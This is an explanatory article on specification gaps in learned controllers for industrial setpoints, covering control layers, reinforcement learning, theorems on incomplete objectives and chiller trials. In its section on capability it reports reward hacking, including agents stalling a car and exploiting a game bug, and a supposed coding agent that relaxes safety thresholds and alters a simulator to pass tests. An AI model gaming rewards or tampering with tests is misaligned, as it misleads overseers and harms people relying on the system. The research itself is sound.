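# Specification gaps in learned controllers for industrial process setpoints

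## What does a learned setpoint controller do, and what is a specification gap?

An industrial plant runs at a set of target values, called setpoints, such as a reactor temperature of 180 °C or a flow of 40 litres per second. An operator, a written rule or a computer program chooses the setpoints, and lower-level equipment works to hold them. A learned setpoint controller is a program that chooses them using a model or policy trained on data or in a simulator, rather than hand-written rules alone. Its owners give it an objective, often a cost or a quantity of energy to minimise, and limits it must respect. A specification gap is a difference between what the people responsible want from the plant and what the objective and limits specify. When there is such a gap, a controller can score well on its objective and still do harm.

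### The layers of plant control

*Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), divides plant control into four tiers: field devices, regulatory control, advanced process control and production control. Field devices are sensors, which measure temperatures, flows and pressures, and valves, pumps and switches, which act on the process. A 2023 security guide from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how these devices form a control loop. A sensor sends its measurement to a controller, which calculates a correction from the measurement and the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve carries out the correction.

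The regulatory tier consists mostly of PID loops, named after the three terms (proportional, integral, derivative) that make up the correction:

u(t) = K_P · e(t) + K_I · ∫e dt + K_D · de/dt

Here e is the error, the setpoint minus the measurement, and the three constants K are tuning values that an engineer picks. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, traces the method to the large continuous plants of the early twentieth century, which began with one operator for each valve. Purely proportional controllers relieved those operators, but the measurement settled slightly away from the setpoint. Adding the integral term removed this offset. Plants also chain loops together in cascades. For example, a temperature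 loop can calculate the setpoint for a flow loop, which moves the valve.

In a large plant, the loops run inside a distributed control system, a network of industrial computers with screens in a control room. Operators use these screens to watch the process, change setpoints and respond to alarms.

Model predictive control (MPC) sits above the PID loops. It uses a mathematical model to predict the process over a window of time, and an optimisation algorithm to find the control actions that best serve an objective within constraints (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*). The controller normally applies the first of those actions, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. MPC became common in refining and petrochemicals at the end of the 1980s, but other industries have adopted it more slowly than its advocates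 expected, as Skogestad notes.

Some plants add an economic optimiser on top, which calculates the most profitable setpoints from prices and a model of the plant. *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, places this optimiser on the same level as the human operator. It also says that industry rarely uses the optimiser and that manual control is still common. However, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), PID control has a mainly technical effect, and a significant economic effect usually requires advanced control that optimises the setpoints of the PID loops.

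Alarms and the safety instrumented system operate alongside these layers. An alarm alerts an operator. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a hazard limit is crossed, regardless of the setpoints from the other layers.

### Where a learned controller enters

A learned controller usually takes over the job of the operator or the economic optimiser. It writes setpoints, and the control loops below it hold them. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The factory's heating network has a gas boiler, a controllable heat store and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make both heat and electricity. Every three minutes, the controller decides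 which units should run and at which of two setpoints, and whether the store should charge, discharge or stand idle.

These decisions overwrite the supervisory rules on a programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer. Local control still operates the pumps and valves. If the temperature in a buffer tank leaves its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the computer restores the original rules, and the learned controller resumes once the temperature is back in range. The original rules are the baseline controller, the conventional control that ran the plant before the learned controller and takes over when it is off.

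Some learned controllers adjust valves rather than setpoints. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes one at a Japanese butadiene column that took over two valve adjustments operators had been making by hand.

Human involvement also varies. In advisory mode, the controller recommends setpoints and a person decides whether to enter them. In closed-loop mode, the controller sends setpoints to the plant without waiting for a person's decision.

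### The terms of reinforcement learning

Researchers often train these controllers by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a policy so that its actions earn a higher numerical reward over time. A hypothetical office cooling plant illustrates the terms. Chillers cool water to about 7 °C, pumps send it around the building, and fans in cooling towers on the roof expel the heat. A controller picks new setpoints every five minutes.

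The state is the information describing the plant at a given moment: outdoor temperature and humidity, water temperatures, the building's demand for cooling, and which chillers are running. Sensors capture only part of it. Lademann and colleagues point out that nobody can tell accurately how full the Darmstadt heat store is, because the water settles in layers of different temperature and the tank has only three temperature sensors.

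The action is the controller's choice of setpoints, say 8 °C for the chilled water and 60% for the fan speed. The reward is a number that follows each action. In this plant it is the electricity used in those five minutes, with a minus sign in front, so that less consumption means a higher reward. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns a state into an action. Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

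J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where R₀ is the reward for the present step, R₁ the reward for the next one and so on, and E stands for the average over chance events such as the weather. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count, and so how long a horizon the policy effectively has. Its influence is easy to underrate. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a kilowatt-hour saved an hour from now counts for 89% of one saved immediately, but a kilowatt-hour saved twelve hours from now counts for only 24%. Training on those terms will seldom favour chilling a storage tank at night for the following afternoon.

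A constraint is a limit that stands apart from the reward. An action constraint limits the setpoints that the controller may send, for example to chilled water between 6 and 12 °C, and software can enforce it before any setpoint leaves the computer. An observation constraint limits what the plant later does, such as keeping every room below 25 °C, and the controller can respect it only by predicting the effect of its actions. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write limits on the state of a plant as probabilities:

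P[x_t ∈ X_t] ≥ 1 − δ_t

The state x at time t must lie in the permitted set X with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For example, a δ of 0.01 allows up to a one per cent chance of an overheated room at each step. No violation is acceptable if δ is zero.

Bloor and colleagues note that MPC can solve the same problem when engineers have a sufficiently detailed model. MPC optimises again at every step, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its computation during training and produces a policy that turns a state into an action with little further calculation.

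Engineers can train a controller on plant records or in a simulator. Records reflect the real equipment, and learning from them puts nothing at risk. But they contain only what operators or earlier controllers did, so they give little evidence about setpoints that nobody has tried. *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries* (Paz Ramos and Busboom, 2025) cites a method for steel rolling that learns from records and is meant for cases where no simulator exists.

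A simulator lets the algorithm try any setpoint as many times as it needs, including setpoints that would ruin a real machine. But the simulator will be wrong in places. The Darmstadt team adjusted theirs to measured data, and over a two-day check its totals were still off by 6% for electrical energy and 5% for gas. Several of the fitted parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests an unresolved error in the model or the measurements. The team plans to make more use of plant records.

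### A specification gap and three other faults

Suppose the cooling plant has a perfect simulator, the best possible policy for its reward, and machinery in good order. The reward penalizes electricity use, and the constraints limit room temperatures. On warm nights the policy runs the tower fans at full speed, because colder water from the towers lets the chillers work more efficiently. The noise keeps people in the flats next door awake. Quiet nights are an omitted outcome, meaning one that people care about but that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. More training would not help because the policy already does what the objective rewards, so somebody has to change the specification.

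A wrong model of the plant is a different fault from a specification gap, as the Darmstadt heating network illustrates. The network must deliver water at a target temperature, and the reward included a penalty for shortfalls. The learned controller fell short by 0.9 K in simulation and 3.5 K on the real plant, while the rule-based baseline fell short by 1.1 K in both. The real trial lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The reward got worse along with the temperature, totalling −297 for the learned controller against −95 for the baseline. Anyone watching the stated objective could therefore see that something was wrong, whereas in the case of the noisy fans the night's reward would have looked excellent.

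A wrong model also differs from a disturbance, which is a change that the controller did not cause. Bloor and colleagues write the plant's next state as

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t)

where u is the control action and d covers uncertain quantities, disturbances among them. A heatwave changes d. The model is structurally wrong when f itself misdescribes the plant, for example by leaving out a pipe that loses heat.

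A policy can also optimise poorly and fail to achieve something that its objective does contain. The Darmstadt reward included operating cost, and electricity prices changed through the day, so a good policy would have run the heat and power units when electricity was expensive and stored the heat. The trained policy did not exploit the price changes. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the controller's lack of forecasts, to reward weights and delayed returns that may have given too little incentive for long-term savings, and to a discount factor that reduced the value of future rewards too much. The reward weights are partly a matter of specification, because they are supposed to express the operators' preferences, so a real case can involve both poor optimisation and a specification gap.

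Broken equipment is the simplest fault to describe. If the chilled-water sensor reads two degrees too low, the loop holds a reading of 7 °C while the building receives water at 9 °C. The objective, the model and the policy may all be sound, and replacing the sensor fixes the problem.

The Darmstadt work also shows that an omission does not always do harm. The researchers judge controllers by five measures: operating cost, security of supply, energy efficiency, wear and carbon dioxide emissions. The listed reward terms cover energy and maintenance costs, temperature deviations, switch-on operations, short running times and the early ending of a training episode, but neither carbon dioxide nor energy efficiency has its own term. On the real plant, emissions were still slightly lower under the learned controller, at 275.8 grams per kilowatt-hour against 279.6. Energy efficiency fell from 74.7%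 to 72.4%, although it had risen in simulation. Three days of operation are too few to tell whether the missing efficiency term contributed to that fall.

### What learning adds

Hand-written optimisers can have incomplete objectives too, although people encounter the problem differently with learned controllers. A model predictive controller or an economic optimiser minimises the cost function an engineer wrote, and if that function leaves out noise, the fans run just as hard as they would under a learned controller with the same omission.

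When an engineer programs a rule such as "start the second chiller above 80% load", a colleague can read it and object. Nobody writes down the behaviour of a trained policy. It depends on the reward, the simulator and the training algorithm together, and people mostly find out what it is by running the policy.

The other change is the loss of habit. Operators and rule-writers keep to a familiar region of setpoints because earlier trouble taught them to, and staying there often protects things that no document lists. A training algorithm has no such history unless engineers build it in. The Darmstadt team built in some by deriving the available actions from the rule-based strategy, with three options for each of four components, or 81 combinations. Even so, the policy left the second heat and power unit off the whole time, kept the heat store permanently active, and switched it frequently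 between charging and discharging. Lademann and colleagues say that this helped keep operation stable, but also that it differed fundamentally from the rule-based strategy and might put operators off. An economic optimiser can also depart from habitual operation, but an engineer can trace its choice back to an explicit model and cost function.

### How widely industry uses these controllers

Learned setpoint controllers were still uncommon in 2026, at least in the published record. Paz Ramos and Busboom reviewed 62 studies of reinforcement learning in the process industries, published up to 2024. Of these, 51.6% were about process control, and most of the applications had been validated only in simulation. In energy supply, Lademann and colleagues (May 2026) found very few studies that applied reinforcement learning to a real industrial energy system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For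 Economics* (2026), which covers many fields, concludes that field applications outside games, language models and robotics are rare and that few are adequately documented. These reviews miss controllers that companies run without publishing, so they probably undercount the controllers in use.

Conventional control is well established in industry. In a survey of the International Federation of Automatic Control's industry committee, PID ranked first for impact, and about two-thirds of respondents said MPC had a high impact (IFAC, 2019). In *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, Badgwell and Bartusiak thought reinforcement learning was unlikely to replace either, but expected it to be useful for tuning controllers, advising operators during upsets and managing plant-wide disturbances such as changes in the weather. The butadiene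 column partly supports their view. Its owner chose a task that operators were still doing by hand and left alone the PID and advanced control that already worked, but it also says the controller has run in routine production for more than four years, which goes well beyond advice. This account comes from the company itself, in coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, the controller's supplier.

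## Why can optimising an incomplete objective make the omitted outcomes worse?

A controller whose objective omits noise can make a plant noisier, even though the objective does not reward noise. This happens when keeping the plant quiet conflicts with saving energy, as it does for the cooling-tower fans. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of trade-off mathematically and proves when optimising an incomplete objective must lead to a bad outcome.

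### A model of incomplete objectives

The model represents the state of the world by L numbers, s₁ to s_L, called attributes. Each measures something a person cares about, scaled so that the person's utility, U(s), rises as the attribute rises. For an office cooling plant, the attributes might be electricity saved, dryness of the air, quietness at night and remaining compressor life.

Each attribute has a lower bound, b. The attributes also share a limited resource, so they must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute. Once the plant is using all of the resource, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

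A designer gives a machine an objective that includes only J of the L attributes. The machine gradually changes the world, within the limits, until the objective is as close as possible to its highest attainable value.

By Theorem 1, if the state settles at some final point, every attribute that the objective omits is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the objective includes electricity savings but not quiet nights, and the plant has settled with quiet still above its lower bound. Because C rises with every attribute, reducing quiet by a small amount ε would free some of the resource, which the plant could use to increase electricity savings by a small amount δ without breaking C(s) ≤ 0. This would raise the objective's value, because the objective depends on savings and not on quiet. The settled point was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption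 that the machine had finished optimising. The same argument works for every omitted attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". For example, quiet is at its lower bound when the fans run at full speed, but that is acceptable if they are barely audible from the flats next door.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states that give the person at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, the theorem covers every incomplete objective that is continuous and increases with the attributes it includes. For each such objective, any u and any omitted attribute, there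 is a number B such that, if the omitted attribute's lower bound is below B, full optimisation eventually reduces utility to u or lower. Conversely, without compactness, this guarantee fails for some incomplete objective.

A state is acceptable if it gives the person at least u. Compactness ensures that one acceptable state scores highest on the machine's objective. From that state, the trade used in the proof of Theorem 1 is still available as long as the omitted attribute has room to fall, which is why its lower bound has to be low enough. The trade raises the score above that of every acceptable state, so the new state must be unacceptable. A machine that fully maximises the objective therefore ends up in an unacceptable state.

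Such an objective can still do good at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is roughly how much utility the person gains per unit of resource spent on it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, and some technical conditions hold, the compactness condition follows. The early trades may then be worth making and the later ones not.

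"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, no attribute may fall below zero, and the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 0 and diversity and well-being at 7.07 each. Utility starts at 14.1, rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5, and falls back to 14.1 when the objective reaches its maximum, where diversity and well-being are both 0.

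Building control has a similar pattern of diminishing returns. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a heat pump warming a house in Brussels and varied the weight that the objective gave to discomfort. They measured discomfort in kelvin-hours (one kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the comfort band). As the weight increased, the energy needed to avoid one more kelvin-hour grew roughly a hundredfold. Relaxing a very strict comfort limit therefore saves a lot of energy for little added discomfort, while relaxing it further saves much less for the same added discomfort.

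### What limits the damage in a plant

In the model, harm can be unlimited only if some attribute can fall without limit, and few things in a plant can. For example, a fan has a top speed, and a setpoint has a configured range. For a plant, Theorem 2 can usefully be read to mean that leaving an outcome out of the objective can cause as much damage as physics and the configured limits allow.

Engineers can therefore reduce the damage without changing the reward. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, describes an air-handling unit whose reward depends only on how far room temperature deviates from 22 °C. Separate logic limits how much the policy can degrade air quality by overriding any action that would push indoor carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. A limit that engineers chose for another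 purpose is less reliable protection. For example, the highest water temperature that a chiller can safely deliver may be well above the temperature at which a building turns damp.

Theorem 1 also relies on every attribute competing for the same resource, and in a plant many do not. The controller can change outcomes only through its setpoints, so leaving an outcome out of the objective does no harm if none of the available setpoints affects it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which Google and DeepMind controlled the chillers of two commercial facilities. Each action in that trial consisted of 12 numbers representing setpoints and on/off commands.

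An omission is also harmless when the outcome improves along with the objective. Using less electricity usually lowers carbon dioxide emissions, but a controller that minimises the electricity bill could raise them by moving consumption to hours when power is cheap but more carbon-intensive. For any omitted outcome, engineers need to find out whether the objective improves when the outcome gets worse, and how bad the outcome can get before some limit stops it.

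Competition of this kind is common in economic optimisation because the most profitable operating point often lies on a limit. If profit keeps rising as a valve opens, the best position is as far open as the constraints allow. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, calls a constraint active when optimal operation requires the plant to sit exactly at that limit. Citing 1970 work by Maarleveld and Rijnsdorp, he writes that keeping to the active constraints is usually the most important part of economic operation. The optimum can lie on several constraints at once, as in a process in *ARRTOC* (2023), a paper on making economic optimisers robust to disturbances, where the calculated optimum lies where three active constraints meet.

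In one of Skogestad's examples, a gas and oil well feeds a separator, and opening the feed valve raises production. If the valve opens too far, the well pressure falls below 170 bar, which may damage the reservoir. A larger version of the example has seven constraints, and the control scheme increases production until it reaches one of them. If an engineer left out the 170-bar limit, the scheme would increase production until it reached another constraint, and this could damage the reservoir.

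Operators running a plant by hand often keep it some distance from its limits, a margin that control engineers call back-off. Skogestad recommends keeping back-off as small as possible at a production bottleneck, because it reduces throughput there. Under the stated objective, the margin counts only as a loss, even if it protects outcomes that the objective omits.

### A worked example: chilled water and humidity

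The following example is invented, and its numbers do not describe any real building. A controller chooses the chilled-water setpoint x, which may lie between 6 and 12 °C. Warmer water is cheaper to produce, so the energy cost is

E(x) = 100 − 4(x − 6)

Chilled water also dries the air. In the systems Luo and colleagues describe, it passes through coils that both cool the air and remove moisture. Warmer water removes less, and in this example the building starts to become damp above 8 °C. The humidity cost is

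H(x) = 3(x − 8)² above 8 °C, and zero at or below 8 °C

The objective includes E and leaves out H. The people in the building bear the true cost, E + H.

| Setpoint | Energy cost | Humidity cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 °C | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| 8.67 °C | 89.33 | 1.33 | 90.67 |
| 9 °C | 88 | 3 | 91 |
| 10 °C | 84 | 12 | 96 |
| 12 °C | 76 | 48 | 124 |

The energy cost falls by 4 with every degree, so a controller that minimises it goes to 12 °C, the edge of the permitted range. It reports a saving of 24%, but the true cost has risen from 100 to 124, and dry air is at the worst level the configured limits allow, as Theorem 1 predicts.

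The true optimum is where one more degree adds as much humidity cost as it saves in energy. Above 8 °C the slope of the true cost is −4 + 6(x − 8), which is zero at about 8.67 °C, where the true cost is about 90.7. Each further degree raises the true cost, although it stays below its value at 6 °C until about 10.4 °C.

Suppose an engineer caps the setpoint at 9 °C and changes nothing else. The controller goes to 9 °C, and the true cost is 91. This improves on the true cost at 6 °C by 9, which is 96% of the largest possible improvement (9.33), even though the objective still omits humidity. Any cap between about 7.2 and 9.9 °C achieves at least half of the largest possible improvement.

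A cap at 8 °C resembles a remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They prove that if a machine keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, each gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. At 8 °C the humidity cost is still zero, so the whole energy saving of 8 is real. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard.

The same difficulty applies to the cap. An engineer who has not thought of humidity has no reason to choose 9 °C and could not infer it from the energy record, where cost falls steadily up to 12 °C. A cap at 11 °C, perhaps chosen to protect a pump, would leave the true cost at 107, which is higher than with no optimisation. A cap can also be too cautious. In a dry climate the humidity cost might be zero over the whole range, and a 9 °C cap would then give up 12 units of savings for no benefit.

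Some real objectives leave out humidity. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses a reward based on electrical power and a penalty for temperatures outside 20 to 26 °C. A richer measure of comfort would include humidity, but the test system lacks the sensor inputs for it. Luo and colleagues rewarded only low energy use and relied on constraints for everything else.

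### What happened when agents became more capable

The controller in the chilled-water example would have done less harm if it had optimised its objective less well and stopped at 9 °C. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether agents trained by reinforcement learning also do less harm when they optimise less well. They used four simulated tasks: controlling automated cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks, called proxy rewards, and scored the trained agents on a separate true reward.

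They sorted the flaws into three kinds:

- **Misweighting:** the proxy contains the right concerns but gives them the wrong relative importance. In a plant, the reward might count compressor wear at a tenth of its real cost.
- **Ontological misspecification:** the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same concept, as when the temperature of the air returning from a building stands in for the comfort of the people inside.
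- **Wrong scope:** the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time. A plant might monitor humidity in its offices but not in its archive.

The categories of misspecification can overlap. Pan and colleagues classify a COVID reward that ignores political cost as ontological, although one could equally describe it as giving that cost a weight of zero.

In their main experiment, they varied the size of the neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies the true reward fell. In four of those five cases, it fell as behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size, which the researchers call a phase transition.

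The clearest case involved cars joining a motorway. The true objective included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged the automated car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the slip road. Stopping it raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway kept their speed. But the passengers in the stopped car made no progress, so the average commute became longer.

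In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones did, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues estimated that this treatment cost more overall, using prices of $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. The result is a failure only if the true objective is to minimise the patient's expected cost. A patient who cares mainly about health might prefer the larger network's treatment.

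Other kinds of capability besides network size also mattered. In the traffic task, giving the agent finer control over its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More COVID testing gave the agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that undervalued smooth movement helped at first and then did harm, although increasing the network size under a similarly flawed proxy had not done harm.

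Some flaws did no damage. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points at checkpoints, so both rewards went up. (A few agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, which earned a high proxy reward for doing nothing.)

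The experiments give plant engineers little support for judging a proxy by whether it has moved together with what they really want in old records. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy and true rewards were strongly and positively correlated, but optimising the proxy could still reduce the true reward. A correlation describes the states a policy has visited, and a better optimiser may visit others where the correlation may not hold.

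These 2022 experiments used simulated tasks, none of them an industrial plant. The researchers designed the flaws, so five failures out of nine cannot be used to estimate how often a plant's reward would fail. Greater capability also does not always make much difference. In Liebeskind and colleagues' heat-pump simulation, model predictive control and two reinforcement learning algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use at the largest comfort weight. Making comfort a hard limit instead of a weighted term in the objective changed energy use by 7 to 33%.

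### Can limiting capability help?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that optimising an incomplete objective can, at least in theory, make the omitted outcomes worse. They consider an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward. They compare this policy with uninformed policies, which are chosen without any information about the environment or the true objective. They call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold set no higher than what the best uninformed policy achieves.

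They first show how much information a fixed objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy r̂ carries about the true reward r*. On the right, p is the largest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is larger when optimising an arbitrary reward would produce nearly worthless results. In a very large world p is very small, so the proxy must carry a very large amount of information about the true reward.

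The result rests on the strong assumptions that the designer fixes the objective in advance and never revises it, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent of each other and of what the agent can attain. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but the groups must still be independent of each other.

Marklund and colleagues then limit the agent. Instead of always taking the policy with the highest proxy reward, it chooses each policy π with probability

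P_λ(π) ∝ P₀(π) · exp(λ · f(π))

P₀ spreads its choices evenly over the best uninformed policies, f is the expected proxy reward, and λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the agent follows P₀, and as λ increases, it favours policies with a high proxy reward. The authors prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: even if proxies are limited to a very small amount of information, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. The law requires that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true value.

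This is an existence proof. It shows that performance starts to improve as λ rises from zero for a specially built proxy, which is the true reward scaled down with random noise added. It does not show that every proxy has a safe level of pressure, and it gives no method for finding that level in a particular plant.

Much of the argument does not carry over to a narrow plant controller. Neighbouring outcomes in a plant usually have similar values. For example, a building supplied with water at 9.0 °C is about as damp as one supplied at 9.1 °C, so the enormous information requirement does not follow. Marklund and colleagues also imagine a coding agent at an electricity company that relaxes safety thresholds to reduce the number of recorded outages, then alters the simulator to pass its tests. A controller that can only send setpoints cannot take such actions. However, random behaviour is harmless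 in the settings they have in mind, whereas random setpoints can overheat a building or wear out a machine, so making a plant controller less competent does not in itself protect the plant.

Keeping the controller close to a known way of operating is more promising, but the choice of baseline matters, as the invented chilled-water example shows. If the baseline setpoints are spread evenly between 6 and 12 °C, the average true cost is 98.7, and applying the formula above with any pressure towards low energy use raises it. The theorem does not help here because the missing humidity cost is a systematic error rather than random noise. If the baseline instead follows cautious operators, who pick evenly between 6 and 8 °C, the average true cost is 96, and pressure lowers it towards 92 because the formula never selects a setpoint that the baseline does not use. Staying in this range keeps the building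 dry, but it also prevents the controller from reaching 8.67 °C, where the true cost would be 1.3 lower still.

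## Which outcomes do plant objectives leave out?

An engineer can protect an outcome only if somebody has thought of it, and people overlook outcomes for several reasons. Operators may follow a rule they never wrote down. The harm may build up over weeks while the controller optimizes only minutes ahead. The plant may have no sensor that measures the outcome, or the harm may fall on another part of the plant or on the neighbours. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same outcome.

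### Rules that operators never wrote down

In a chiller trial that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, the people involved tried to write down everything a plant needs. Luo and colleagues presented a detailed record of this attempt at a machine-learning workshop in 2022. One site was a university campus where a single chiller plant cools several buildings. The other was a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

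The reward for each five-minute step was negative energy use, so everything else people wanted from the cooling system had to be a constraint. The controller's 12 actions included the water temperature of each chiller, how many chillers, cooling towers and pumps to run, and the flow of water to the towers. The team wrote 59 constraints on these actions and 24 on the plant's later sensor readings. A typical constraint on the readings kept a water temperature at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C).

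At each step, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the action constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes for each combination, along with the highest or lowest value that each constrained measurement would reach. The program discarded the combinations that seemed likely to break an observation constraint, allowing a margin for uncertainty. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but in 5% of steps it tried one with less certain predictions to gather data.

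The learned controller and the plant's rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* attributes the 9% saving to the campus site and describes the evidence as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Engineers had already tuned the rule-based controller, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant. The savings were greatest in cool weather and at low demand, when the equipment had spare capacity.

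Writing the constraints took a lot of work. A facility manager could look at a particular situation and say whether it broke a rule, but could not list every rule in advance. Recognising a violation requires a judgement about one situation, whereas a complete list has to cover situations that nobody has met yet. The managers had also never needed to express their rules as mathematics. One of the observation constraints looked like this:

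t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

Here t₁ is a temperature reading, and the other symbols are other measurements or values the manager picked. The formula appears to describe a limit that varies between l₁ and h₁ as the measurement o₁ changes, with 3 degrees of tolerance and a ceiling at h₃.

Rules that are each sensible can also conflict. Suppose that every running chiller needs its own pump, that hot days require three chillers, and that a manager has limited the plant to two pumps. No action satisfies all three rules on a hot day. In the trial, conflicts sometimes left the learned controller with no permitted action, and the rule-based controller took over. The team traced these conflicts and worked with Trane to fix them. They also compared the two controllers' decisions and several times found that the rule-based controller had taken an action forbidden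 to the learned one. They relaxed those constraints, which were too tight.

The trial therefore mainly reports constraints that were too tight or in conflict, and it does not report harm from a missing one. The lack of reported harm is weak evidence that the list was complete, because a missing constraint is harder to notice than one that is too tight. A constraint that is too tight can leave the program with no action to send, or forbid something the old controller did routinely. When a constraint is missing, the program keeps running, energy use falls and every listed constraint holds. To find the error, someone would have to notice the harm in the building or ask why the old controller never did what the new one was doing.

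The learned controller often ran the cooling towers harder than the old rules did. In the hypothetical office cooling plant, this strategy kept the neighbours awake. The paper reports energy use and how well the controllers met their constraints, but not noise.

### Outcomes slower than the controller's horizon

The trial team did not let the controller choose the order in which the chillers start and stop. The plant could change this order only every few weeks, and the managers wanted to balance running hours between the machines over several weeks. A model would have had to predict weeks ahead to maintain that balance, but the trial's model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Choosing the number of running chillers was a milder version of the same problem, because no chiller was to turn on and off more than once in two hours. The team therefore wrote rules by hand to choose the number and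 left the remaining settings to the learned model.

Adding a slow outcome to the reward would not have solved this. The office cooling example used a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step. At that rate, a penalty that arises a week later counts for less than two billionths of an immediate one, so the controller would behave almost exactly as if the reward left it out.

Fouling is even slower. Mineral scale, biofilm, dust and corrosion build up on a chiller's heat exchangers and reduce its capacity and efficiency over months or years, until somebody cleans them. Luo and colleagues describe fouling as a change that the controller has to adapt to, and nothing in the trial suggests that the learned controller made it worse. However, the trial could hardly have detected such an effect. The two controllers ran the same chillers on alternate days, which removed most of the influence of the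 weather but also meant that any fouling affected both. If the learned controller's settings had sped up fouling, the rule-based controller would have used more energy as well, and the gap between them might barely have changed.

In wastewater treatment, the slow outcome can be the health of the bacteria that treat the water. *Prioritize effluent quality, operational costs or global warming?* (Stentoft, Munk-Nielsen and colleagues, 2021) describes a model predictive controller that plans when to switch a treatment tank's air supply on and off over the next 24 hours. Experienced process engineers set minimum and maximum times for the air to stay on or off, so that the controller does not harm the bacteria. None of the objectives tested includes a term for the bacteria, so only these limits protect them from an unsuitable switching pattern.

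### Outcomes without a sensor

Treatment plants blow air through wastewater so that bacteria can turn ammonium into nitrate. In tanks without air, other bacteria turn the nitrate into nitrogen gas. Both processes can also release nitrous oxide (N₂O), a greenhouse gas nearly 300 times as strong as carbon dioxide.

The air supply uses about half of a wastewater treatment plant's electricity, so it is an obvious place to save. *Methodology for Energy Optimization in Wastewater Treatment Plants. Phase III* reports that a plant in San Pedro del Pinatar, Spain, cut its consumption from 1.03 to 0.61 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre in three phases, the last of which added a new aeration control system. Plants can also save electricity by lowering the setpoint for dissolved oxygen in the water.

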